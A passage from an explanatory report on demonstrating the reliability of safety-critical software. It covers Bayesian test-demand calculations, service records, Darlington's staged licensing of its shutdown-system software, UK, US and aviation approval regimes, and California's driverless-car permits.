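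They considered three assessors who were between 60 and 83 per cent confident in 10⁻⁴ before testing. Each also allowed a 5 per cent chance that failures clustered and a 5 per cent chance that they tended to be spread out. Their confidence at first rose almost as it would have with independent tests, then peaked and fell towards zero, although no test had failed. The allowance for clustering caused the fall, and the other allowance made almost no difference.

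The table applies the same approach to the assessor with 75 per cent initial confidence and adds a 5 per cent chance of clustering. Each entry is the lowest confidence in 10⁻⁴ consistent with her beliefs.

| Failure-free demands | Believes in 10⁻⁵, tests certainly independent | Believes in 10⁻⁵, 5 per cent doubt | Believes in no faults, 5 per cent doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
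| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 38,850 | 99% | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% | 94% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% | 94% |

The third column falls because even a program that meets the developers' target should fail about three times in 300,000 demands. If there are no failures, a broken test rig becomes the better explanation. A fault-free program would never fail, so a long run without failures is not evidence against it, and the fourth column stays near 94 per cent. That figure cannot rise further because more successes cannot distinguish a fault-free program from a rig that passes everything.

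These are worst cases, so they don't show that a regulator should prefer fewer tests. With a 5 per cent doubt, this assessor gains nothing from more tests after about 36,000 and can't reach 99 per cent at all, so further effort should go into reducing the doubt. If she believes there are no faults, she can reach 99 per cent by reducing the doubt to below about 0.8 per cent. She could run a deliberately faulty version of the program to see whether the oracle catches it, or ask a second team to build its own demand generator.

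Salako and Zhao also found cases in which seeing a few failures eventually makes the assessor more confident than seeing none. A failure shows that the demands can be difficult and that the oracle is working, so later successes are stronger evidence.

### After a failure and a fix

When a protection system fails a test, the developers have to find and correct the fault. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, showed that it is then more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the correction made no difference to reliability. Discarding the earlier results and starting a new series of 4,603 tests on the corrected program is less conservative.

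*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares how many test demands are needed under conservative Bayesian inference with how many are needed by an assessor who at first considers every value of p, the probability of failure on demand, equally likely. In both cases, the aim is to support a claim that the software has a 99 per cent probability of handling its next 46 demands correctly. The totals include failed tests.

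| Failures so far | Total demands, Littlewood and Wright's rule | Total demands, conservative version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

If the software fails on the 1,000th demand, starting over would require 4,602 more tests, but Littlewood and Wright's rule requires 8,229 more. The rule requires more tests after an early failure because fewer successes preceded it. If the software fails near the end of the first series, the two approaches require almost the same number.

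The rule also removes a supplier's incentive to keep testing and correcting until some version happens to do well, which could work if each correction erased the earlier failures from the record. EDF Energy's engineers knew exactly what had caused the strain detector's failures when they reconfigured it and ran a new set of tests, which makes setting aside the earlier results easier to defend. A strict assessor would still have counted those failures.

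However, a corrected program could be worse than the original, as happened with the American telephone network, so the assumption that a correction changes nothing is not the most pessimistic one. Littlewood and Wright's rule sets the number of tests, but the licensee still has to examine the change and repeat the relevant independent checks.

The totals in the last column are much larger because Salako and Muhammad discarded most of what the assessor believed. They kept only the probabilities that p lies below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or above one in 10,000. An assessor who considers every value of p equally likely sees only a one in 10,000 chance that p is below 10⁻⁴. Development evidence should usually support a much stronger starting belief, so the totals are not a target for real projects. But they show how heavily the usual answer depends on the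 exact shape of the prior distribution, which few people could justify.

Earlier work on conservative Bayesian inference mostly solved special cases one at a time. Salako and Muhammad give a general solution for this type of claim that accepts any number of ranges and any number of failures. Under this solution, if an assessor divides the possible values of p into only two ranges, a single failure reduces the guaranteed probability of future success to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it. In the least favourable reading of her beliefs, software in the better range is perfect, so the failure must have come from software in the worse range, where her stated beliefs don't rule out software that nearly always fails.

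Salako and Muhammad argue that the zero is correct, since it reflects how little the assessor could state. She can avoid it by stating more, for example a separate probability that p lies between one in a million and one in 10,000. Software in that range is good but imperfect, so it could have produced the failure. Without the lower limit, the good software would again be perfect under the least favourable reading. She should write down the range and its probability before testing begins. If she adds them after a failure, a reviewer will reasonably suspect that she chose them to save the claim.

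### The limits set out in 1993

Some industries require far lower failure rates than nuclear plants claim for a single system. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour had prompted their earlier work on whether anyone could demonstrate such rates. Demonstrating that rate with 99 per cent confidence by testing alone would take about 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or some 525,000 years. With a thousand computers running in parallel, it would still take 525 years.

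Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software*, concluded that statistical methods cannot establish such low failure rates for either ordinary or fault-tolerant software. A fault-tolerant design may combine several versions of a program, each of which can have a moderate failure rate. But to work out the rate for the combination, engineers must know how often the versions fail together. Measuring this would again take an impossible number of tests, and Knight and Leveson's 27 programs are evidence against assuming that the versions fail independently.

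Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined the other ways to establish reliability. Engineers can track how the failure rate falls as they correct faults and extrapolate the trend, calculate a whole system's reliability from its parts, or argue from good engineering practice. Littlewood and Strigini found that none of these could usually demonstrate the reliability that the most critical roles require.

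Faster computers now help to shorten testing. May and Chen at Bristol have modelled the testing of software on simulated hardware, where thousands of tests could run at once. With 1,000 simulated systems, the 88 years of testing needed for 10⁻⁶ would shrink to about a month. The applicant would then have to show that the simulated hardware behaves like the real equipment, including its timing.

Faster testing does not correct an error in the demand profile, and such an error matters more when the claimed probability of failure is lower. Suppose the engineers overlook a type of demand that makes up one in 100,000 of the plant's demands, and the program fails on it every time. The true probability of failure is then at least 10⁻⁵, regardless of the test results. The omission hardly affects a claim of 10⁻³, but it makes a claim of 10⁻⁶ false. Nobody can be sure of having listed every type of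 demand this rare, for the same reason that nobody can complete a list of failure modes.

Prior beliefs do not remove the limit either. If an assessor is 75 per cent confident that the software has no faults, and certain that the tests are independent, 46,050 failure-free demands raise her guaranteed confidence in a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per demand to only 76 per cent. The tests add little because software that fails slightly more than once in a million demands would pass that many about 95 per cent of the time. An applicant may still argue for 10⁻⁶ from mathematical analysis of the code, but it should not present such a test series as confirmation.

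### What a service record is worth

The same formula applies to demands in service as to tests. Their one advantage over tests on a rig is that they follow the plant's true operational profile. But an applicant can count past demands towards a claim only if four conditions hold.

- **The version is the same.** This includes the settings and configuration data, which caused about half of the recent software failures in American reports. A record from before an update describes a different program.
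- **The operational profile is the same.** Ariane 4's software had a good record until Ariane 5 gave it a different flight path. A record from another plant counts only if that plant produces the same kinds of demand in similar proportions.
- **Staff would have noticed and reported every failure.** A needless trip is obvious. A missed pressure trip may not be, if the temperature trip shut the reactor down a second later and nobody checked which signal came first.
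- **Someone has counted the demands.** Years in service are not a substitute. When four divisions running the same program respond to one pressure rise, that is one demand, not four.

The second condition rules out many of the records that suppliers offer. Inspectors said in the study for ONR that it is hard to gain much confidence from the record of similar software in a similar application, because a program can work for one set of inputs and fail for a slightly different set. They had accepted arguments from past use when the system itself had run for years on the same plant. This was more common at older facilities, where the alternative was often to replace equipment that had worked for decades.

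Suppose all four conditions hold and the pressure trip has met 50 real demands without a failure. Setting (1 − p)⁵⁰ equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.058, so the record supports a claim of at most about 6 failures in 100 demands at 95 per cent confidence. This is better than the 3 in 10 that ONR assumes when the operator gives no justification, but it is nearly 60 times too high to support a claim of 10⁻³. If staff would have noticed only half of any failures, the figure doubles to about 12 in 100.

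At one demand a year, those 50 demands take 50 years. Supporting a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand at the same confidence would take the plant about 3,000 years. Twenty identical plants running the same software could collect 200 demands in ten years, which would support about 1.5 × 10⁻². A system that has run for 30 years without a demand has provided no direct evidence about whether it would respond to one. Its record does show that it rarely trips the reactor unnecessarily and that its hardware and self-checks have kept working.

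Service records are more useful for improving the tests. Each real transient shows how pressure, temperature and flow moved together, and engineers can replay the recorded signals or use them to correct the test profile. If the plant produces a kind of demand that the profile left out, the licensee learns that its tests covered less than it thought.

A failure in service is also much stronger evidence about reliability than a success. Software with a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand has less than a 5 per cent chance of failing at least once in 50 demands. If it failed once, the licensee would have good reason to doubt the 10⁻³ claim, even if the software had passed 4,603 tests before installation.

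## How nuclear regulators have approved digital systems in stages

Nuclear regulators have staged the approval of digital systems in three ways, which people often confuse. The first is by design maturity, where the regulator accepts a design before its details exist and inspects the details later. The second is by power or scope, where the reactor runs at low power first, or the licensee puts computers into minor equipment before the protection system. The third is by operating experience, where the regulator uses the system's record in service to decide whether to approve the next stage. Regulators have regularly used the first two, but they have rarely based a decision on operating experience.

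### Four permissions at Darlington

Darlington, east of Toronto, has four reactors, and each has two computer-based shutdown systems. The rod system drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core. The poison system injects gadolinium nitrate, which also absorbs neutrons, into the heavy water around the fuel. Each system must be available at least 99.9% of the time. Ontario Hydro operated the plant, and AECL, a state-owned company, developed the shutdown systems.

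For *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993) interviewed engineers from both organisations, a reviewer from the Atomic Energy Control Board, and each side's consultants. Their account shows four separate permissions.

| Date | What the regulator allowed | Evidence at the time | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1982 | Designing fully computerised shutdown systems | A proposal | Keep them as simple as past designs |
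| February 1986 | Installing the trip computers | Corrections made after an audit | Revise the program description, set up an independent review, plan long-term maintenance, supply missing documents |
| November 1989 | Running at 1 per cent of full power | Completed inspection of the rod system's code | Full power waited for the inspection of the poison system |
| February 1990 | Running at full power | Completed inspection of both systems | Redesign the software |

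Ontario Hydro expected computers to save about a million Canadian dollars and to make late changes easier. Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1994), in *Case study*, say the utility decided to use them in 1982, but the regulator's list of milestones spreads the decision over 1982 to 1985. According to that list, the utility went ahead before AECL had finished its feasibility study.

Canada had a quality-assurance standard for software at the time, but no detailed code of practice for software that shuts down a reactor. In September 1985 the regulator's auditors found that the developers were not always following their own plan. A month later the regulator objected that the developers had started writing code before issuing the specification. It still approved installation in February 1986, with conditions that covered only documents, reviews and maintenance, not how often the software might fail.

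The regulator's doubts grew in March 1987, when its reviewers found discrepancies in the documents it had received and could not tell whether the software carried out its requirements. They warned Ontario Hydro that the software might delay the licence. Kurt Asmis, who directed the division responsible, recalls in *Inspection of Safety Critical Software* that his staff had a standard list of accidents and knew which ones needed the shutdown systems. But they did not know how the software could fail, how likely each failure was, or whether redundancy, diverse design and testing would make failure less likely.

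The regulator hired David Parnas, a software engineer then at Queen's University in Ontario. By September 1987 he had concluded that the software was not good enough for a safety-critical role, mainly because nobody could review it properly. He recommended new documents, random testing and a restructured program. Experts from the nuclear industries of four other countries advised the regulator that there might be a serious problem. In November 1988 Ontario Hydro's own review found that the software did not meet its original design standards.

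Ontario Hydro and AECL accepted the new documents and the random testing but refused to restructure the code. They wanted to keep the existing code because nobody had found a safety-related fault in it, it copied the logic of a hardware shutdown system at the Bruce station, and it had a good history, which new code would lack. Nancy Leveson, whom Ontario Hydro hired for a second opinion, thought the code could be reviewed but recommended a safety analysis and some changes. The revised versions that arrived around the end of 1988 contained only minor changes. By then the regulator could see that any major change to the code would seriously delay the plant.

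### Comparing the code with its specification

In January 1989 Parnas proposed that the engineers verify the program rather than rewrite it, by showing that it did what the specification required and nothing else. The two sides agreed to this in May.

The work had three parts. One team rewrote the requirements as tables, in which each row gave a condition and the output it called for. Another team went through the code and wrote a similar table for each routine, showing what the routine actually did. A third team compared the two sets. Wassyng and Lawford (2003), in *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods*, who both worked on the project as consultants to the utility, reproduce one of the original tables, for a trip on low readings. For a single signal, in its raw units, it comes down to this:

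| Reading | Output |
|---|---|
| Below 2,745 | Trip |
| From 2,745 to 2,795 | Stay as before |
| Above 2,795 | No trip |

A requirement written in English might have specified only that the system trip when the reading is low and reset when it recovers, leaving open what should happen at 2,770. A table has to cover every possible reading exactly once, so whoever writes it must decide what happens there. If the code tripped at 2,745 as well as below it, the table taken from the code would differ from the required one, and the third team would have to find out why.

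At one point, up to 30 people worked on the comparison. They had no specialised tools, so they did the proofs by hand and drew up the tables in Excel. The specifications, code and proofs filled 25 thick binders for each shutdown system. Alan Wassyng signed up for six weeks and stayed nearly ten months. Richard Taylor, the regulator's reviewer, redid many of the proofs himself and questioned the utility wherever his results differed from the utility's.

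The people involved disagree about what the inspection found. Parnas told Craigen and colleagues that it exposed one major error that earlier tests and reviews had missed, and that an ambiguous document had caused the error. The engineers at Ontario Hydro and AECL maintained that nobody had discovered a safety-related problem, and that they needed the formal methods only to get the licence. Craigen and colleagues conclude that the code did change in a few instances where safety was an issue. A separate analysis, which traced possible hazards back through the software, found no error that could cause a hazard but led to 42 changes.

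### From 1 per cent to full power

The low-power licence was granted after only the rod system had been inspected. This order was defensible because a reactor at 1 per cent power contains much less energy and, if it has only just started, far fewer radioactive products, so a missed trip would do less harm.

Low-power operation, however, provides little evidence of how the software will behave at full power. In the later version of the program, for instance, the limit on neutron power depends on which of four settings the operators have requested. One is for low power, and running the reactor only on that setting does not test the other three.

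About three months passed between the two licences. If the plant needed a trip once a year on average, there was a 78 per cent chance that it would not need one in that time. The move to full power depended on the inspection of the poison system's code, and the reactor's behaviour at low power was at most a minor part of the evidence. Parnas was also unimpressed by the tests that had been running on site for months. When he visited, the staff who processed the results by hand were several months behind, and he found a discrepancy in the one result he asked to see.

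On 23 February 1990 the regulator wrote to Ontario Hydro that the software was "acceptable for the present" but unsuitable in the longer term. The utility had to help define a proper standard before redesigning the software, and the regulator asked for a plan by 30 April. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software certification experience in the Canadian nuclear industry*, report that the regulator gave the utility "a number of years" for the redesign. The redesign was mainly meant to make the software easier to maintain. Everyone concerned, including Parnas, thought the plant should have its licence, though Taylor said the regulator was still not fully confident that all was well.

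The inspection took about 35 person-years. The computers for the shutdown systems cost about 16 million Canadian dollars. A quarter of that went on verification, four times what the utility had expected to save by using computers. Delay cost far more, because interest on the unfinished plant came to 20 million dollars a month. Craigen and colleagues estimate that the software delayed the licence by at least two or three months, at a cost of 40 to 60 million dollars, and perhaps by as much as a year. Parnas points out that vibration and bearing problems were also delaying the plant, so the software may not have caused all of that cost.

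### The redesign and the second approval

In the early 1990s, Ontario Hydro worked on the standard and on written procedures for each step, and tried them on real projects before using them at Darlington. The new process started with the mathematics. Engineers wrote the requirements as tables, designers did the same for the design, and programmers worked from those tables. A separate team checked the design against the requirements and the code against the design.

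The redesigned rod system had more than 200 functional blocks. Lawford and Wassyng report that the team used the theorem prover PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify about 70 per cent of them. The team argued by hand that the rest were correct, because those blocks depended on timing or on the order in which the program ran its tasks. It also repeated by hand everything PVS had checked, because a fault in the tool could have hidden an error. The regulator then audited samples of the work.

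Machine checking therefore saved less labour than one might expect. It helped most when something changed, because the engineers could rerun all the PVS proofs overnight and see which no longer held, whereas a comparable check in 1989 had taken months.

Some misunderstandings arose even with precise tables. Wassyng and Lawford describe a timing tolerance that did not clearly apply to one internal calculation. One group decided that no limit applied, and another decided that no tolerance was allowed. Each used the precision of the tables to defend its reading, and the resulting design was very different from what the verifiers expected. In another case, nobody could remember the reason for a decision made 15 or 20 years earlier, and the team kept a requirement that later caused a problem.

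By November 2000 the regulator's staff were presenting their assessment of the redesign at a conference. The four reactors had spent much of the decade running on software that the regulator had called unsuitable for the long term. The process is still in use, slightly modified, according to *Alan Wassyng*, a short biography by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### What each side took from it

Asmis concluded that regulators should expect inspections of critical software to be mathematical, but should focus the effort where mistakes are likely. At Darlington, people had written the code by hand from English descriptions, so he thought every line needed inspection. The tools that turned it into machine code had a good record in service, and his staff checked them only through testing. This was less strict than the British approach at Sizewell B, where the operator compared the contents of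 the memory chips with the source code. Asmis also wanted software to be treated like any other component, which a plant could change or replace through an agreed process.

Taylor thought that Ontario Hydro should have rewritten the program in the first place, though he allowed that it may not have known how.

Glenn Archinoff and R. A. Brown of Ontario Hydro put the blame elsewhere. They wanted a standard agreed before development starts and no changes to the ground rules during it. They also felt that the regulator had had too much influence on the design. Parnas replied that the regulator had influenced the inspection, not the design. Some of the utility's managers became reluctant to computerise anything else. They could justify a change on technical and economic grounds, but not the risk of an open-ended licensing bill.

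The complaint about the ground rules is fair, because Ontario Hydro received an agreement in principle in 1982 and permission to install in 1986, but learned only in 1989 what the regulator would accept as proof. However, the utility had already broken its own development plan by 1985, and a change of rules did not cause that.

Canada had still not settled on one approach 20 years later. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's November 2010 slides, *Regulatory perspectives on software for nuclear applications*, list several ways to build confidence in safety software, including aviation-style certification, independent third-party assessment, and Finland's requirement that equipment of a certain safety class be certified.

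### Hold points and consents in Britain

British nuclear site licences have standard conditions for construction, commissioning and modifications. The licensee divides the work into stages, and the regulator may require the licensee to get its consent before moving from one stage to the next. A boundary that requires this consent is called a hold point. Typical hold points come before the first safety-related concrete is poured, before fuel is loaded into the reactor and before the reactor starts up. The regulator can leave minor boundaries to the licensee's own reviewers.

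Sizewell B is the obvious example for software. The inspectorate's consent to operate the primary protection system depended on the safety case, which included a large independent assessment. The minister announced this condition to Parliament more than three years before the reactor first started up in January 1995.

At a hold point, the licensee must produce the evidence while the regulator can still stop the work, so the value of a hold point depends on how early it comes.

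### Accepting a design before there is a site

Britain also lets reactor designers apply for acceptance of a design before anyone has chosen to build it. A design that passes this generic design assessment receives a Design Acceptance Confirmation, but whoever builds the plant still needs a licence and the consents.

In December 2011 the regulator gave the UK EPR design interim acceptance, with a list of 31 issues that the designers had to close before final acceptance. Six concerned control and instrumentation. Its requests on these included design information for the new hardwired backup, a firm plan for independent checks on the protection system, and a method for justifying smart devices. The regulator would not allow safety-related construction of the reactor buildings to start until the designers closed the issues. They did so, and it gave final acceptance in December 2012.

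Much of what they produced that year was plans, because the final protection software did not yet exist. EDF was still planning its statistical tests in 2017. When the regulator closed an issue in 2012, it was therefore accepting the method, and the results had to come later, under the site licence.

A regulator can fully accept a design and still leave issues open, as happened with the UK HPR1000, a Chinese design. The assessment began in 2017 and covered the designers' main claims first, then the supporting arguments, then the evidence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Step 4 Assessment of Control and Instrumentation for the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022) recommends acceptance on control and instrumentation grounds. It also records nine minor shortfalls and 24 findings for a future licensee to address.

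Some of these matters were substantial. FirmSys, one of the computer platforms, fell significantly short of the production standards expected in the highest safety class, although the designers had a suitable programme to make up the difference. The requirements for all the platforms and systems lacked clarity and traceability. The assessor judged that the safety justification needed significant further work, but that none of the outstanding matters undermined the generic design.

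That conclusion is reasonable if it is read only as a finding that the architecture could work, with a hardware-based secondary system diverse enough to back up the computers, and that there was a credible way to get the missing evidence. The assessor did not find that the protection software was good enough. The trouble at Darlington also began with unclear requirements, so a licensee that took over this design, which nobody has built in Britain, would need to deal with that finding before its programmers started work.

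### American design acceptance criteria

The United States has a more formal version of the same idea. The NRC can certify a reactor design by regulation, and a company can then obtain a single licence to build and operate a plant of that design. Certification normally requires an essentially complete design. This was a problem for digital equipment, because a plant might not start up until 15 or 20 years after its designers chose the computers, which would be obsolete by then.

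In the 1990s, the NRC chose to certify some areas of a plant's design before the details were developed. For these areas, the design includes acceptance criteria for how the builder must develop the details and what the result must satisfy. These criteria are part of a longer list of inspections, tests and analyses for the whole plant. The NRC must find that the plant meets every criterion on the list before the operator may load fuel.

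For the high-pressure trip, the certified design would fix the four divisions, the two-out-of-four vote and the conditions that cause a trip, but it would not include any code. The criteria would require the supplier to follow set phases, such as defining the system, writing the software, integrating and testing it, and installing it, with a documented review at each. NRC inspectors would then check the records of each phase against the criteria.

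The NRC approved the AP1000 reactor in stages. It certified the design in 2006, approved an amended version at the end of 2011 and licensed two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia soon afterwards. It left parts of the protection system's development for later inspection. In August 2022 the NRC found that the first unit had met all its criteria, and the operator loaded fuel that autumn.

These criteria fix the rules in advance, as Ontario Hydro had asked. But many of them describe a process, and following it does not establish a failure probability.

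### From minor equipment to whole protection systems

Existing American plants adopted digital systems piece by piece. A licensee can make a change without asking the NRC first if it meets certain conditions, including that it does not noticeably increase the likelihood of a malfunction or make a new kind of accident possible. In 2018 the NRC explained how to apply this test to digital equipment of low safety significance. The guidance excluded the replacement of a whole protection system, which still needs a licence amendment.

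The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Update on Recent Developments in Digital I&C* describes how the agency extended this grading. In January 2021, the agency told reviewers to match the depth of their common-cause failure review to a system's safety significance. In October 2022, it issued guidance on how licensees can use safety-integrity certificates when buying commercial digital devices for safety-related work.

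The NRC reviewed systems of greater safety significance one at a time. At Wolf Creek in Kansas, it approved programmable chips for the logic that isolates the main steam and feedwater lines. In January 2010 it approved the first complete digital replacement of a protection system at an operating American plant, for the three units at Oconee in South Carolina. Duke Energy, the operator, had to satisfy the 1993 policy on diversity. It installed the equipment at one unit in 2011 and at the others during later refuelling shutdowns. But the NRC had approved all three together, so it did not require successful operation at the first unit before installation at the second.

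The review at Oconee was long and required a great many documents. In 2018 the NRC introduced a streamlined process for designs that build on a platform it has already approved. The licensee can submit less and obtain approval before the supplier has run the factory acceptance test. The NRC first used the process in August 2021, for the computers at Waterford in Louisiana that calculate how close the reactor is to damaging its fuel. This applied staging by design maturity to an operating plant. Because the NRC decides on the design and the supplier's plans, it has to rely on the licensee's supervision and its own inspections for the test results.

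Limerick, in Pennsylvania, is a much larger step. In September 2022 its operator, Constellation, applied to move the reactor trip, emergency cooling and isolation logic of both units onto one digital platform. Putting so many functions on shared computers makes common-cause failure matter more than it did at Waterford. Anyone who cites Limerick as a precedent in 2026 should take its conditions from the NRC's safety evaluation and the licence, because the application shows only what Constellation requested. They should also check which common-cause policy the reviewers applied, since the commissioners changed it during the review.

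NRC staff have also looked for weaknesses in their process by studying the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which involved a digital change the aviation regulator had certified. They found no significant gaps in their rules for digital systems, but listed things to maintain or improve. This finding is only mildly reassuring because the staff were assessing their own process.

### How seldom experience has decided

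No regulator in these cases set a number of demands or years in service that the system had to complete before the next permission. Darlington's low-power period was too short to provide such evidence, and the Oconee units followed the refuelling schedule. In Britain, the extended on-site run of a new protection system is a trial before approval. When British inspectors accept the record of old equipment on the same plant, they treat it as a reason to leave that equipment in place, not as a step towards a new permission.

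Operating records give limited evidence of a protection system's reliability, mainly because the system is rarely called on to act. Darlington's four reactors had run for roughly 32 reactor-years by 2000. If each reactor needed one trip a year and the software never failed, that record would support a claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure probability was no more than about 9 in 100 per demand. The requirement was nearly a hundred times stricter. In 1998, Littlewood and colleagues likewise thought that the record of safety-critical computers in several industries was successful so far, but far too short to conclude that any of the systems was free of dangerous design faults.

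Operating experience has had more influence on decisions to reopen approvals than on decisions to extend them. A single failure in service can lead the regulator to reopen an approval. Commercial aviation accumulates flying hours fast enough for regulators to use them as thresholds for some permissions, but a single reactor accumulates operating hours too slowly for this.

### When the plant is already built

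The danger in staged approval is that each stage makes it harder for the regulator to refuse approval. Darlington is the best test of this because the regulator had serious doubts and the plant was almost ready.

There is evidence that the cost of delay affected the decision. In January 1988 the regulator told Ontario Hydro to redesign the rod system's software. A year later it noted that major changes would mean a major delay, and it settled for an inspection of the existing code, leaving the redesign until after the licence was issued. The only alternative was to go back to hardware, and the special equipment would have taken a year to obtain. At 20 million dollars a month, the interest for that year would have been 240 million dollars, 15 times the price of the shutdown computers.

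The regulator still withheld both licences until the inspections were complete, which cost the utility tens of millions of dollars, and it later got the redesign it wanted. Parnas, who had been the software's severest critic, called it probably one of the most exhaustively analysed programs ever written. The regulator compromised mostly on maintainability. Nobody can know what it would have done if the inspections had found the program unsound throughout while a finished reactor stood idle.

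February 1986 was probably the easiest time for the regulator to make installation depend on a specification that someone outside the project could check. Auditors had already found that the developers were not following their plan. The regulator asked for documents instead, and the computers had been installed by the time it had read them.

The other cases suggest that a lot depends on whether another system can do the job in the meantime. When regulators objected to the EPR's control systems in 2009, the British version had not been built, so the designers could add a hardwired backup by changing the drawings. Oconee and Waterford were already running on older equipment, and if the NRC had refused, they could have kept using it for as long as they could find spare parts. Vogtle had no fallback. By the time of its last inspections, the two units had cost well over 20 billion dollars, and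 failing a software criterion would have left a finished reactor with no protection system it could use.

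## Deciding how far each stage goes and what earns the next

Aviation regulators have written into their rules how much service an aircraft needs before airlines may use it in a riskier way, which nuclear regulators have seldom been able to do. The best-known example is long-range flight by twin-engined aircraft. California later created a similar series of permits for driverless cars. Neither gives a general method for deciding how large the next step should be, but a short probability calculation can help.

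### Two engines over the ocean

When a twin-engined airliner loses an engine, it has to reach an airport on the other one, so regulators limit how far from an airport it may fly. In 1953, American rules set the limit at 60 minutes' flying time on one engine. Chiles (2007) dates the first relaxation to 1977, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), the agency made approvals of up to 120 minutes possible in June 1985 and up to 180 in 1988. ETOPS originally stood for "extended twin-engine operations".

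Airlines wanted the longer limits because two engines burn less fuel than three. TWA's twin-engined Boeing 767 used 3.2 tonnes less fuel per hour between Boston and Paris than the three-engined L-1011, according to EncycloReader, an online encyclopaedia. TWA spent $2.6 million on each 767 to meet the 120-minute standard.

The FAA first approves the combination of aircraft and engine, then each airline's maintenance, training and flight planning.

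| Permission | Service normally required first | In-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 250,000 engine-hours across the world fleet | At most 0.05 at approval, and at most 0.02 once airlines have made the required corrections |
| Up to 180 minutes | At least a year of reliable 120-minute flights | At most 0.02 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | Depends on the route; beyond 240 minutes, the airline needs two years at 180 or more | At most 0.01 |

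The service periods for 120 and 180 minutes come from 1988 guidance, which the FAA summarised in the US Federal Register (2003). The shutdown rates come from the FAA's design rules and a companion rule on rates after approval, both reproduced on the website CustomsMobile. The 250,000-hour requirement was still in force in September 2026, when CustomsMobile last checked its copy of the design rules.

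Fifty twin-engined aircraft flying ten hours a day would accumulate 250,000 engine-hours in about eight months. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, they would have about five shutdowns, which is enough to count. The rule exists to prevent accidents in which both engines stop far from land. These are much too rare to count, but the FAA can estimate their frequency from single shutdowns. If each engine shuts down once in 50,000 hours and the aircraft is always three hours from an airport, the chance that one of the two engines stops in any hour of flight is 4 × 10⁻⁵, and the chance that the other stops during the next three hours is 6 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying these gives a double-shutdown rate of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

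That multiplication is valid only if the engines fail independently. But a mechanic can make the same mistake on both, so ETOPS maintenance rules restrict one person from doing the same job on both engines during one visit.

The measured rate is also imprecise. A fleet with five shutdowns in 250,000 hours has an observed rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, but at 95 per cent confidence its true rate could be as high as 0.042. The FAA compares the observed 12-month average with the limit and adds no statistical margin. This is workable partly because the limit still applies after approval, when the fleet accumulates many more hours.

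The FAA also assumes that some engines will fail. Under its "preclude and protect" approach, good design and maintenance make a diversion unlikely, but the airline must still carry enough fuel for one and have a suitable airport within reach. The cargo hold's fire suppression must also last long enough for the diversion.

A digital protection system seldom gives an early warning like the shutdown of a single engine, because identical programs fail together. A plant with a diverse backup has a closer equivalent, since staff can count the events in which only one of the two systems responded, though these are few.

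### The Boeing 777 without the years of service

Boeing wanted its 777 to have 180-minute approval as soon as the FAA certified the aircraft, before any airline had flown it. In May 1994 the FAA issued special conditions that replaced service experience with five elements: design for reliability, lessons from earlier aircraft, tests, demonstrated reliability, and a system for tracking problems. The FAA did not consider any one of them sufficient. The tests included 3,000 simulated flights for the engine and its housing and 1,000 flights for a complete aircraft. European regulators limited the 777 to 120 minutes for its first year, EncycloReader reports.

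Once the 777 was in service, the FAA could check how good the substitute evidence had been. It concluded in the Federal Register notice that a more thorough examination of the test engines could have revealed most of the early failures. The manufacturers had taken the engines apart after the 3,000 cycles and noted the condition of the parts, but they classed some oddities as minor deviations and did not investigate how these might develop. The same conditions later caused engine shutdowns and diversions.

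For two new versions of the 777, the FAA therefore required a complete teardown and an analysis of every abnormal part. It also dropped the requirement for a fixed 1,000 flights, because it now considered the engine test adequate for finding faults that repeated take-offs reveal, provided the examination afterwards was good enough.

The Boeing 777 is a reasonable precedent for an applicant who wants to use other evidence in place of years in service. But the applicant should expect the regulator to ask about every anomaly in the tests, including those that did not count as failures.

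### California's permits and the suspension of Cruise

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. For years the DMV required no minimum test mileage for moving from one permit to the next, and the company had to certify that it had tested enough.

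In April 2025 the DMV proposed requiring car manufacturers to drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before applying to test without one, and another 50,000 without one before applying to deploy. For heavy trucks the figure was 500,000 miles. The DMV revised the proposal after public comment, so an applicant should check the regulations in force for the current conditions.

Driving 50,000 miles without a failure supports only a claim, at 95 per cent confidence, of no more than one failure in about 17,000 miles. The United States has roughly one police-reported crash for every 500,000 miles driven, and deaths are far rarer. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it matches the average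 American driver. The required mileages are therefore useful as an entry requirement that excludes companies with very little experience, but they cannot show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

The best-known test of the Californian system involved Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors, and came before those mileages. On 10 August 2023 the utilities commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

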